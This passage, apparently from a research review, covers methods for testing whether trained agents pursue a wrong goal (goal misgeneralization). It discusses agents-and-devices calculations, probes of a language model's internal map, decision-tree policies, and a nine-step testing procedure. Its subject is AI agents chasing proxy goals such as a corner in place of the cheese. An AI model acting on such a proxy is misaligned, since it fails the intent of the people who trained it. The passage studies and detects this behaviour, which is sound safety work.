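| Shortest route to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly identifies the third row as a capability failure. It can't distinguish the second row from the fourth, because the paths in both are purposeful, so the tester still needs the reward or a broken relation to know which goal is wrong. The same calculation can then rank the possible goals, as it did for the corner and the cheese.

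This demonstration is neat but easy, because it uses scripted paths instead of paths from trained networks, and the random walker looks nothing like the other three. The result also depends on which rules count as devices. The coin agent's apparent goal, "move right", is close to a fixed rule, so a different list of devices might change the result for that agent.

The method doesn't scale either, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. A grid has a few hundred squares that might be the goal, but in a complex environment it is hard to list the possible goals, let alone say how likely each one is. The calculation also soon becomes too large. One way to model an agent with a given goal is to train a new agent for every candidate reward, which they call intractable. For larger systems, testers have to use rougher checks, such as the obstacle tests described earlier.

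### Looking inside the agent

An agent may also go to the wrong place because it is mistaken about where the target is. Testers often can't tell this from a wrong goal by watching behaviour alone, but they might by examining the network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the internal activity of the language model that walked through text grids. The probe identified about 70% of cells correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal square within a couple of squares of their true positions.

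They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from pursuing a different goal. The figure needs a baseline, though, because there are only four possible moves and sometimes two are equally good, so even an irrelevant map would make some wrong moves look right.

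It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity at the probed positions one layer at a time, the model's choices didn't change. Its choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, at certain other positions in the text.

A probe could still make a moved-target test more informative, although this is an inference. Suppose the tester moves the cheese and the mouse goes to the old corner. If the probe indicates the cheese's new position, the mouse has probably registered the move and ignored it, which points to a wrong goal. If the probe indicates the old corner, a mistaken belief is more likely.

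Some policies are simple enough to read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes a policy that is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about what the agent sees. The tree had learned to cross a grid containing lava, with the goal always in the same corner. Its rules amounted to following the wall and avoiding lava, and none of them referred to the goal. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the rules had suggested it would. Marton calls this goal misgeneralization, but "capability failure" better describes an agent that gets stuck. Reading the tree showed which change to test, but most agents are far too large to read this way.

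### A combined procedure

The steps below are a synthesis of methods from both literatures, not a published procedure.

1. **List the proxies.** Start with the features that always accompanied the target in training, and add the targets of any earlier training stages. The Alan Turing Institute, in *Agent Goal Misalignment Testing*, warns that thorough testing would mean anticipating every way an objective could be misread, so treat the list as incomplete. A model of how training shapes preferences may help to rank the entries. Brown and Young fitted theirs only to agents with one stage of training, and it still predicted the preferences of agents with two.
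2. **Build a revealing level for each proxy.** Move the target away from the feature, or put the feature somewhere else. Work out where an agent with that proxy would go, and drop the level if it would pass. Confirm that the target is still reachable.
3. **Choose how to judge the result.** Use the reward if it is available and can be trusted in these levels. Otherwise, write a relation that holds for every acceptable way of doing the task. Set the tolerance and the number of runs before seeing any results.
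4. **Check the agent's skill.** Keep source cases where it succeeds, and include a change that demands a new route but leaves the proxy and the target together. An agent that fails here isn't ready for a test of its goal.
5. **Run the pairs and record where the agent goes.** Count separately the runs in which it reaches the target, the place a proxy predicts, or neither.
6. **Rule out a false alarm.** Look at the follow-up case in the form the agent receives, and repeat the runs. Check whether a setting outside the network, such as how often a robot looks at the scene, explains the failure.
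7. **Test for competence in the failed level.** Add an obstacle on the way to the wrong place. If the agent gets round it and still goes there, a wrong goal is the likely explanation. In a small environment, the agents-and-devices calculation can support this, and a probe may show whether the agent has located the target.
8. **Narrow down the goal.** Find the proxies that predict what the agent did, and build new levels where they disagree with each other.
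9. **If nothing fails, search more widely.** Let a program vary the levels, including the target's position, and look for high regret if the best result is known or for unexpected end points if it isn't. Add any new proxy to the list and return to step 2.
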